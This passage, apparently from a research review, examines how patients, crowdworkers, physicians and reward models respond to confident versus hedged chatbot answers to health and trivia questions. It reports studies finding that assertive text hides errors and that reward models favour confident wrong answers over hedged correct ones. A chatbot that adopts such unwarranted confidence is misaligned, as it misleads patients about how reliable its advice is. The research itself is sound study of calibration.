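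*Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* found a similar preference among patients at several hospitals. On a seven-point scale, they rated ChatGPT's answers an average of 0.70 points higher than text from hospital websites, and their comments praised its clarity and fuller explanations. Similarly, in the video experiment with two versions of a consultation, many viewers who chose the more uncertain doctor said they wanted to be better informed. In both cases, people may be rewarding explanation, whether it comes with confidence or doubt.

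People can rate the less directive answer higher. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, online participants rated chatbot replies to patients above physicians' replies for quality, trust and empathy. The researchers coded the wording and found that the chatbot used less directive and more collaborative language than the physicians. It also offered more validation and more medical information, so the result doesn't show that people dislike firm instructions. But if participants had simply preferred the most commanding answer, they would have rated the physicians higher.

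### Confident and tentative health advice

No health rating study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed only how confident an answer sounded. In the closest study, *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Ten replies were accurate and five were not. Eight were worded confidently and seven tentatively.

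Accuracy mattered most. Trust was about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was inaccurate. Tone seemed to matter little, and participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident whichever wording it used. Averaging the published scores within each combination of wording and accuracy gives a more detailed picture:

| Reply | Scenarios | "Sounds confident" (1 to 7) | "I would follow the advice" (1 to 7) |
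|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, accurate | 5 | 5.39 | 5.10 |
| Tentative, accurate | 5 | 5.33 | 5.16 |
| Confident, inaccurate | 3 | 4.01 | 2.62 |
| Tentative, inaccurate | 2 | 4.10 | 3.73 |

Participants thought accurate replies sounded more confident, regardless of wording. This may be because any answer they already agreed with sounded confident to them. They were also least willing to follow advice that was confident but wrong. Only 11% thought one such reply, which claimed that heartburn is never dangerous, was accurate. A tentative reply that blamed a headache with disturbed vision on "probably just eye strain or dehydration" convinced 36%. People may find a moderate, hedged error more believable than a sweeping one.

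That explanation is only a guess, because wording and subject varied together. The confident mistakes were about a rash, heartburn and a fever, while the tentative ones were about chest pain and a headache. An AI tool wrote the conversations, the researchers themselves decided which replies were accurate, and every participant saw the scenarios in the same order. Some participants did say in written comments that words such as "probably" and "maybe" lowered their confidence in the advice. Two language models sorted those comments into themes, and nobody checked the result by hand.

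*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a cleaner experiment outside health, which randomly assigns each text a hedged, neutral or confident tone, whether or not the text contains an error. The researchers change only marker words, such as "might" or "definitely", and check that the edits don't alter other features such as length. A health version could show a correct and an incorrect explanation of the same headache, each in all three tones.

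More confidence doesn't always make an answer more persuasive, at least in general fact-checking and debates about opinions. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) separately varied the detail and confidence of AI responses, and 304 American participants recorded their beliefs before and after reading one. Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs most. Highly confident responses also moved people towards the AI's position, but fewer people switched sides. Wu and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the responses, so a rater might still score the most confident version highest.

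### Assertive text and unnoticed errors

The best-known evidence that raters miss errors in assertive text is older and is not about medicine. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in an initial set of 900 texts, and another scored the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors had much less effect.

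The researchers then used hidden instructions to vary the writing style. They told the model either to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well, or to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. Two other versions used instructions for simple or complex language, and a baseline had no style instruction. Five models produced 1,500 texts in total. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored quality, marked errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity.

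The researchers also checked a sample of 300 texts carefully themselves. After leaving out refusals, they compared the share of texts in which each group reported a factual error:

| Style instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Hosking and colleagues counted more factual errors in assertive texts, but crowdworkers reported fewer in them, even though they had been instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers conclude that people trust assertive text more and are less likely to spot its errors.

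The cautious texts had fewer errors partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because 300 texts spread over five styles leaves only about 60 for each. The 24.6% figure represents roughly 14 texts with errors. Hosking and colleagues counted the errors themselves, and they don't treat their counts as strictly unbiased because they had designed the experiment. Even so, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

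### What the 0.68 correlation can show

Across the texts, ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, so they shared a little under half of their variation (0.68² ≈ 0.46). Complexity had a weaker correlation with quality, at 0.53.

Assertive answers may score higher because people prefer assertive text, because a model writes more firmly when it has a good answer, or because raters call an answer assertive when they think it is good. The wording of the task makes the last explanation more likely. Crowdworkers answered a question headed "Persuasiveness" about how "assertive and persuasive" the response was. Someone who thinks an answer is excellent will probably find it persuasive, even if its tone is mild.

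Refusals complicate the comparison further. The models refused 3.5% of requests with no style instruction and 24% when instructed to be cautious. A refusal doesn't sound assertive, and it doesn't help someone who wanted a recipe or a summary. Many refusals would therefore lower both ratings together and create a correlation even if raters didn't care about tone. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out when they compared error rates, and found much the same pattern with them included. They don't say whether they also left refusals out of the 0.68 figure.

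The style instructions provide somewhat better evidence about the direction of the effect, because the researchers set the style instead of only observing it. Assertive texts got slightly higher quality scores than the baseline, and cautious texts got the lowest. However, telling a model to write as if it were unfamiliar with a topic changes more than its tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction wrote that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A low score for that answer is reasonable. In a health setting, the equivalent would be marking down a chatbot for failing to answer, which is little evidence of how people would rate a full answer with an honest "probably" in it.

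Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that training on ratings had made a model more assertive. They compared Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command 52B. At the same quality score, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF may raise assertiveness more than quality.

The comparison is at most suggestive, because the models differed in size, training data and standing instructions. Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on human preference scores, so both models had learned from raters. Llama 2's average quality score was lower, at 3.52 against Command's 3.72, so its assertive style did not lead to higher ratings overall. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. The more useful finding may be that Command scored well while sounding less assertive, so raters' approval doesn't have to depend on an assertive tone.

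### Advice that feels right

A rater who can't check an answer may also judge it by whether it fits what they already believe. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) tested this with 1,502 American adults. Each participant read fictional conversations in which advice came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The researchers changed only the name of the source.

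In two of the conversations, the researchers also varied whether the advice matched common expectations. For a person trying to lower their cholesterol, the intuitive advice was to eat less saturated fat, while the counterintuitive advice allowed full-fat dairy but cut carbohydrates. For a person with chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to get emergency care, while the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux, because the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely. The researchers designed all of the advice to be accurate.

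Participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Intuitive advice scored 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12, a gap about as large as the one between the nurse and the AI sources. The gap between intuitive and counterintuitive advice did not depend reliably on who gave the advice. It was 0.48 points for chest discomfort and 0.20 for diet.

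Wrong answers may also get high ratings because they repeat popular beliefs and so feel right. Participants in the HealthTap study may have trusted some low-accuracy answers for this reason, whatever their tone. The chest-pain result also complicates the idea that people want reassurance. People found the more cautious advice, to go to hospital, more credible, although it was also more familiar. Landrum warned in an interview for Dolan's (2026) *People trust human nurses more than AI* that the experiment measured how people evaluate health advice, not whether they can tell when it is wrong.

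### Do physicians make better raters?

Developers might expect physicians to be less easily impressed by style than laypeople, because physicians can recognise medical mistakes that laypeople can't. A small study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), gives some support to this. Ten laypeople rated the answers of three chatbots uniformly favourably and barely distinguished between the chatbots. Their ratings were inconsistently related to those of five physicians. Laypeople tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate, but they tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those more accurate.

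Specialists can also reject chatbot answers decisively. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at three levels of expertise compared physicians' advice about medicines with a chatbot's in 70 cases. They preferred the physicians' answers between 97% and 100% of the time. The most expert evaluator found factual errors in 56% of the chatbot's answers and 17% of the physicians'. The evaluators agreed almost perfectly about which answer was better but much less about which answers contained errors, so something besides the errors they each identified must have led them to prefer the physicians' answers.

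Results from mental health are less reassuring. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both general users and therapists rated AI answers above those of licensed therapists on every quality they scored. Even so, the therapists who rated the answers were reluctant to recommend AI for anything beyond general information.

In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026) showed 123 Norwegian teenagers and 31 health professionals pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a professional, without naming the source. Among the teenagers, 52% favoured ChatGPT's answers and 19% favoured the professionals', compared with 42% and 35% among the health professionals. The health professionals' weaker preference for ChatGPT could be due to chance, although 84% of them reported a problem with at least one answer, compared with 49% of the teenagers.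 To hide the source, the researchers had removed disclaimers such as "As an AI, I cannot provide a diagnosis", so neither group saw all of ChatGPT's original caveats.

Presentation influences experts too. *MedArena* (2026), a platform where clinicians choose between chatbot answers, found that the preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. Length no longer predicted clinicians' choices once the researchers controlled for other features, but bold text and lists still did. Controlling for style changed the order of some leading models but left the overall ranking much the same.

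In the HealthTap study, physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them lower for accuracy, strength and completeness than doctors' answers, while those who didn't know rated the two about equally. The groups had only three and six physicians, but the result is a reason to hide the source from expert raters.

None of these studies varied assertiveness and compared its effect on physicians and laypeople. The nearest comparison is between crowdworkers and researchers in the 2023 experiment. The researchers, who had no special training in gin or household products but had checked the texts carefully, found more errors. Hosking and colleagues also found that crowdworkers' quality scores followed errors more closely when the crowdworkers had to look for errors first. Hiring physicians may therefore help less than expected if they have to choose between answers quickly, by overall impression.

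## What do people do when a chatbot says it is unsure?

To learn whether a hedge protects patients, researchers have to record whether people accept the hedged answer, whether they look elsewhere, and whether they end up right. Ratings alone aren't enough, because liking an answer is different from acting on it. In the main health experiment of this kind, a simple "I'm not sure, but" helped people reach more correct answers but made them less keen to use the system again.

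### Eight medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 American crowdworkers answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. They chose questions that most lay people couldn't answer and that a quick web search wouldn't settle. Participants could use any source. The researchers preregistered the experiment, filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

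Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine called "AI system A". The text came almost unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a search chatbot, in July 2023, and included links to sources. The system was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. The first group saw only plain statements, which began with "Yes" or "No". In the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

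The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right. All three groups read the same text apart from the opening words.

| Result | No hedge | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
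| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Intention to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by six points and raised the share of correct answers by nine. Both differences were statistically significant. Nearly all the improvement came on questions the AI got wrong, but participants who saw the hedges still answered those questions incorrectly more than half the time.

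The people without AI were the most accurate, and they were faster, taking about 1.6 minutes per question compared with 2.1 for the group that saw unhedged AI answers. They reported doing their own web search for 93% of questions, while the unhedged group did so for 19%. Hedging recovered most of the accuracy that people lost by consulting a system that was right half the time, but it didn't make the system worth consulting.

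Hedges seem to have worked partly by leading people to check other sources. Participants in the first-person group said they had used the AI's answer for 57% of the hedged questions and 73% of the unhedged ones. They searched the web for 34% of the hedged questions and 23% of the unhedged ones. Some of their caution may also have spread to answers without a hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without hedging, this group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. Those two figures come from separate exploratory analyses, so the comparison is only suggestive.

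### Better answers, less wish to return

First-person hedges helped people most but also made the system least appealing. Participants' intention to use it fell from 3.25 without hedges to 2.91 with them, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal in its answers". But their beliefs about whether the system was competent, honest and well-meaning barely changed, with the average rating going from 3.90 to 3.86.

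A company that judges wording by whether users come back could therefore remove a hedge that was helping them. The drop was only a third of a point, though, and what people say about using a system again may not match what they do. The result also doesn't show whether a rater would prefer a hedged or a plain version of the same answer. People in the hedging groups saw both kinds of answer, but to different questions, so nobody chose between two versions of one answer.

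Participants had good reason to want to use the system less, since it was wrong half the time and they did better without it. Their reluctance therefore doesn't prove that they disliked honesty. The group that saw no hedges was more willing to return, despite getting the worst results. A hedge would do more harm if it drove people away from a chatbot that was nearly always right, but this experiment couldn't test that.

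### "I'm not sure" or "it's not clear"

With impersonal hedges, people's intention to use the system was 3.36, about the same as with no hedges and significantly higher than with first-person hedges. But the benefits were weaker. Accuracy was four points higher than with no hedges, a difference that could be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues found no reliable difference in accuracy between "I'm not sure" and impersonal hedges, so we can't conclude that impersonal wording keeps users at the cost of accuracy. The evidence that "I'm not sure" is less appealing is stronger than the evidence that it works better. Impersonal hedges also clearly lowered agreement with the answers that contained them, from 85% to 71%.

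The researchers asked participants when and why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 people who had seen hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer that particular question, for example because its sources conflicted. People who saw first-person hedges were more likely than those who saw impersonal ones to blame the system's own limitations (21% against 7%), and less likely to blame poor sources or a hard question (41% against 52%).

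"It's not clear" may appeal more than "I'm not sure" because it suggests that nobody knows, whereas "I'm not sure" suggests that the speaker is at fault. Patients had similar doubts about doctors who said "I don't know". But if a chatbot merely lacks a fact that any pharmacist could supply, "It's not clear" misleads the patient about where to get help.

A few participants were more cynical, suggesting, for example, that the system was trying to avoid liability or seem human. Someone who thinks a chatbot says it is unsure for legal protection has little reason to check the answer.

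### Paid participants and an unreliable system

The participants were paid crowdworkers answering set questions rather than asking about their own symptoms. A worried patient might check more carefully, or might accept whichever answer brought relief. The researchers excluded 252 of 656 completed responses under preset quality rules, so the final sample was probably more attentive than ordinary users. The eight yes-or-no questions cover very little of medicine and leave out advice about what to do next.

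The system's low accuracy matters even more. Copilot's answers date from 2023, and the researchers chose questions so that half of the answers would be wrong. A more accurate chatbot would make fewer errors that a hedge could help people catch. By a rough calculation, if people reacted to right and wrong answers as they did here, but the system was right 90% of the time, they would get about 83% correct without hedges (0.9 × 88.5 + 0.1 × 33.0) and 86% with first-person hedges, compared with about 77% without AI. The benefit of the hedge would shrink from about eight points to three, and people would now do better with the AI than without it.

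That calculation assumes that people's reactions would stay the same, but people who find a chatbot reliable may stop checking its answers. A hedge would then make more of a difference when the chatbot is wrong.

### Plain statements and early mistakes

Zhou and colleagues, who also looked for a bias against hedges in preference data, used a trivia game to test how a chatbot's wording affects whether people rely on it. They asked about obscure capital cities so that people would have to go by the wording. Twenty-five participants saw only the start of each reply from an AI called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on replies that expressed certainty nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements about as often. When the reply began with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

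If people treat health answers the same way, removing "I'm certain" from a doubtful answer does little good. They would rely on "The cause is stress" about as much as on "I'm certain the cause is stress", and only a hedge would signal that they should be careful.

Hedges had a far larger effect in this game than on the medical questions. One reason may be that players could look something up just by clicking a button. They also never saw Marvin's answer, whereas Kim's participants read a full paragraph with sources. The outcomes differed too, since someone who checked a medical answer and found it right still counted as agreeing with the AI.

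Zhou and colleagues then had three new groups of 25 play 50 rounds, with the complete answers and feedback after each round. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. In one group, Marvin always used strengtheners for right answers and hedges for wrong ones. The other groups got five misleading replies in the first 20 rounds, then 30 rounds in which the wording reliably indicated whether the answer was right.

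| Marvin's early replies | Good decisions, first 20 rounds | Good decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers with strengtheners | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

The group whose wording was reliable throughout averaged 97%. People therefore recovered fully from early underconfidence but not from early overconfidence, even after 30 reliable rounds. Early overconfidence also seems to have made people less wary of hedged answers. Participants who saw it relied on 9% of hedged answers, compared with 3% in the initial test, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong.

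"Lasting" here means the rest of one session, and the groups were small. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to filter out people who weren't trying. Marvin's players learned at once whether they had chosen well, but a patient who accepts a wrong explanation for a headache may not find out for months, if ever, and so has less chance to learn how far to trust the chatbot's tone.

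### The same hedge in another language

Wording that makes English speakers cautious may not work in another language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, repeated the first trivia task with 45 people fluent in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, so the study could compare the same people across two languages.

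Participants relied on answers with strengtheners (expressions of certainty) 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Chatbots hedge more often in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do, but this may not make their answers safer, because readers have less reason to treat a hedge as a warning if hedging is normal politeness.

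To estimate the danger, Rathi and colleagues multiplied how often people rely on strengtheners by how often an answer with a strengthener is wrong:

$$\text{overreliance risk} = P(\text{rely} \mid \text{strengthener}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{strengthener})$$

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the risk was 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7.5%, in English and 0.79 × 0.15, or about 11.7%, in Japanese. Multiplying the rates assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, which is reasonable only if they can't tell which answers are wrong. The researchers took the error rates from a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects and the reliance rates from geography trivia, so the percentages don't apply to medicine. Even so, developers shouldn't assume that a hedge tested in English will protect patients who use another language.

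### More detail about the doubt

A single hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't tell the reader which part is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detail about the uncertainty would help. They gave 192 Americans eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model that got four right. Every participant had a degree and none worked in medicine.

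One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a single uncertainty percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, with a percentage for each. The last group saw the answer's words shaded red, with darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability.

| Uncertainty shown for | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
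|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people more accurate, and shading the words increased agreement with the AI. This may be because the shading shows how predictable a word was rather than whether the claim is true, so a fluent mistake may have little red shading and look reliable.

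The diagram had a different drawback, which was that participants who saw it checked the answers less. They clicked a source link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One explained that the AI seemed "to summarize all key information". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without outside help, but if so, they judged it no better than people who had no diagram. Participants may have felt that a detailed explanation of the uncertainty made checking unnecessary.

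These results don't contradict the benefit of "I'm not sure, but", because percentages and shading differ from a hedge in words. The newer study also had less overreliance to correct. Its participants who saw no uncertainty information agreed with the AI on 67% of questions, compared with 81% for Kim's participants. The newer study put a search panel beside each question, and many participants said they already knew that chatbots make mistakes. Its uncertainty estimates came from the model, which is often overconfident when wrong, so some errors would have come with little warning.

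People may need advice on what to check more than a more precise measure of the chatbot's doubt. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary confidence cues with a tool that picked out doubtful passages, explained the concern and suggested what to do. The 18 participants checked long answers more efficiently with the tool. The study was small and not about health, but the approach resembles safety-netting, in which a clinician tells a patient what is uncertain and what to do about it.

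### Warnings about chatbots in general

Many chatbots show a standing warning that AI can make mistakes. Unlike a hedge, this warning isn't tied to a particular answer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the capital-city game) asked whether fuller warnings would help people use chatbots for health. They randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or a set of cards describing risks. Some cards were specific to health, and some explained how language models produce errors.

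The cards lowered trust by a moderate 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific ones lowered it further. But they did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. People who knew more about AI did feel more confident after reading them, while people who were less fond of analytical thinking felt less confident. The experiment didn't test whether participants could tell good answers from bad, and neither lower trust nor self-rated confidence shows that they could.

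Disclaimers on individual health answers made little apparent difference in the survey by Denecke and Gabarron. Depending on the scenario, about 50% to 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion after an answer with a disclaimer, compared with about 41% to 88% after an answer without one. The scenarios differed in too many other ways to isolate the disclaimer's effect, but the seriousness of the symptom and the quality of the advice probably mattered more.

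### Putting the hedge on the wrong answer

Ideally, a chatbot would hedge when it was likely to be wrong and not otherwise. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much this matters, using a puzzle instead of medical questions. A person describes a piece, and an AI that can see the pieces chooses one and places it. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people in the UK and asked what they would do after each move. The AI, GPT-4.1, had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

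Some participants saw only the AI's original message. Others also saw a precise description of the piece it had picked. For two more groups, the researchers hedged some of the descriptions. For one, they used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they added a hedge when the model's probabilities for which piece was correct were widely spread. A final group saw the original message and the board.

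| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Description | 79% | 57% |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, hedges placed by the model's estimate | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

With only the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Adding the description helped a good deal, even without hedges, because participants could compare the piece with the instruction. People with well-placed hedges did better still, judging the moves about as well as people who could see the board. With hedges based on the model's estimate, participants rejected many more right moves and were no better at telling right from wrong than with the description alone.

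The model placed its hedges almost at random. Of the 42 moves it hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves in the study. The experiment shows that badly placed hedges are of little use, but it doesn't show that a model can never place them well. Across all the recorded games, the model's uncertainty was a weak but real sign of its mistakes.

Yet Kim and colleagues also placed hedges at random, and theirs helped, probably because the hedges prompted some participants to check the answers with a search engine. People watching the puzzle had only the message to go on, so a misplaced hedge gave them a reason to reject a good move, and they couldn't discover the mistake. Poelitz and colleagues say that Kim and colleagues found no gain in accuracy. That is true when comparing hedged and unhedged answers seen by the same group, but the group that saw first-person hedges was more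 accurate overall than the group that saw none.

Random hedging also becomes harder to justify as chatbots improve. Suppose that a hedge raises people's accuracy by $g$ points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by $l$ points when the AI is right. If the AI is wrong for a share $w$ of questions, hedging at random helps only when

$$g\,w > l\,(1-w), \quad\text{or}\quad w > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

In the medical experiment, impersonal hedges raised users' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 when the AI was right. By that estimate, these hedges help only if the AI is wrong more than 43% of the time. First-person hedges raised accuracy by about eight points on wrong answers and lowered it by about four on right ones, which puts their threshold at roughly 30%. These figures are imprecise. They also compare hedged and plain answers within one group, so they leave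 out any general caution that hedges create. The three-point gain estimated earlier, for a chatbot that is wrong on one question in ten, includes that caution. That chatbot's 10% error rate is well below both thresholds, so without the added caution, hedging its answers at random would reduce the number of correct decisions users make.

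## What do reward models learn about hedged answers?

Reward models help determine whether a chatbot still hedges after training, and so whether its hedges can protect patients. Counts of hedges in preference data show that raters disliked them only slightly. But when researchers gave reward models the same answer with and without a hedge, most of the models penalised the hedge heavily, even when the answer was wrong. This evidence comes from trivia, maths, exam questions and general chat, not from patients' questions.

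### Hedges in the preference data

Zhou and colleagues, who ran the capital-city game, also examined four public preference datasets. These covered answers to general questions, summaries, synthetic instructions, and conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, had trained a reward model on the same datasets, so the researchers could compare the data with that model.

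They checked how many of the chosen and rejected texts contained each kind of epistemic marker:

| Text contains | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| A strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedges and strengtheners were both slightly but significantly more common in the rejected texts. In head-to-head comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.

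Raters therefore mildly disliked hedges but did not favour strengtheners. This counts against the idea that they reward a chatbot for saying it is certain. The danger to patients remains, though, because players in the capital-city game trusted plain statements about as much as statements with strengtheners.

The counts can't show that raters rejected a text because of its hedge. The two texts in a pair also differed in content, length and accuracy, so raters may have rejected a hedged text because it was wrong. Some common hedges are close to refusals. Zhou and colleagues' list of hedges from chatbots' answers includes "it is possible" but also "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and a rater who rejects the second phrase may simply want an answer.

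### A slight dislike and a large penalty

Zhou and colleagues then tested OpenAssistant's reward model. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?", each with only the opening of a reply, like "I think it's". They compared the model's scores with how often people had relied on the same kinds of opening.

| Opening | Average reward score | People relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
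| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 10% |

The scores follow the same order as the raters' choices, with plain text first and hedges last, but the gap is far larger. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 5.89 points implies that raters would choose the plain opening over the hedged one 99.7% of the time, but their choices in the training data were close to even. If "9% less often" means a split of 54.5 to 45.5, the scores should differ by 0.18 points.

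The unfinished replies probably account for some of this exaggeration. Reward models are trained on whole answers, so their scores for a fragment such as "maybe it's" may be a poor guide to how they would score a complete answer with a hedge in it. In later tests on complete answers, the same reward model penalized hedging much less.

The reward model also scored plain openings 3.2 points above strengtheners, although people treated the two alike. That gap was larger than the 2.7 points between strengtheners and hedges. The model may have learned to penalize padding as well as doubt, since "I'm certain it's" adds words without adding information.

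### The same answer with high or low confidence

Leng and colleagues avoided the problem of unfinished replies by adding a confidence score to complete ones. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts, each with a better (chosen) and a worse (rejected) answer. They added a line such as "Confidence: 2" to the end of an answer, drawing the number at random from 0 to 3 for low confidence or 7 to 10 for high. They also put an instruction to give such a score before the prompt, so that the line would make sense.

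Their main test covered a standard reward model, ArmoRM, and a chatbot called Tulu 2 that its developers had trained directly on preference pairs. Researchers can calculate a reward score from the word probabilities of a chatbot trained this way. Both models went through four conditions:

| What the model compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected answers, no confidence scores | The chosen answer usually won |
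| Chosen answer with low confidence, rejected answer with high | The rejected answer won much more often |
| The same chosen answer with high and low confidence | High confidence usually won |
| The same rejected answer with high and low confidence | High confidence usually won |

Only the last two conditions compare identical answers. It is reasonable for a good answer to score higher when it claims high confidence, so the clearest sign of bias is the last condition, in which the worse, rejected answer scored higher when it claimed more confidence. Even this isn't the same as rewarding a confident error, because a rejected answer may be correct. One of the examples is a guide to cleaning a car, and the worse of two such guides might still deserve a confidence score of 9.

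The other reward models that Leng and colleagues tested also favoured high confidence, to varying degrees. When the researchers removed the instruction asking for a confidence score, the bias remained but was smaller. Preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the bias probably carried over from other kinds of text. Further training on pairs that rewarded low confidence in rejected answers reversed the bias for those answers.

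### Five reward models and one hedge

In a more recent study, *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions with known answers. Each answer came in a plain version, "The answer is…", and a version hedged in words, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". The researchers could therefore check whether a reward model favours a plain answer that is known to be wrong, which Leng and colleagues could not do.

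They first set out how an unbiased reward model should rank the four possible answers, provided it is capable of judging the question. With $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one, $U$ for added uncertainty and $r$ for the reward score, the ideal is

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

For a question about the capital of Australia, a reward model should rank "Canberra" first, then "I'm not entirely sure, but I think Canberra", then the hedged version of "Sydney", and plain "Sydney" last. Hedging should raise the score of a wrong answer and lower the score of a right one, but never so far that a wrong answer scores higher.

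None of the five models followed this order reliably. Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table shows this drop for each model, then the share of questions on which the model scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated plainly. An ideal model would score close to 100% in the last four columns.

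| Reward model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Maths | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 27% | 38% | 31% | 39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 2% | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3% | 6% | 24% | 17% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 6% | 28% | 63% | 9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 1% | 2% | 8% | 10% |

The maths problems are at primary-school level. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, PlausibleQA pairs factual questions with believable wrong answers, and BigBench is a mix of reasoning tasks. Skywork-Llama-8B had this bias even though it led a public ranking of reward models when the study was written.

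The reward models often rank a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the wrong answer ranked higher more than half the time. Skywork-Llama-8B, for example, ranked the hedged correct answer higher on only 27% of the maths problems.

OpenAssistant's model had the smallest fall in accuracy, but adding that fall back to its accuracy with hedges gives only about 50%, no better than guessing. The same model gave hedged openings low scores in Zhou and colleagues' test. On complete answers, it scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher about a third of the time.

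AllenAI's model was an encouraging exception on PlausibleQA. It scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version 63% of the time, and the hedged right answer above the plain wrong one 78% of the time. But on the maths problems, those figures fell to 6% and 35%. A reward model that treats hedges sensibly on one subject may therefore penalise them on another.

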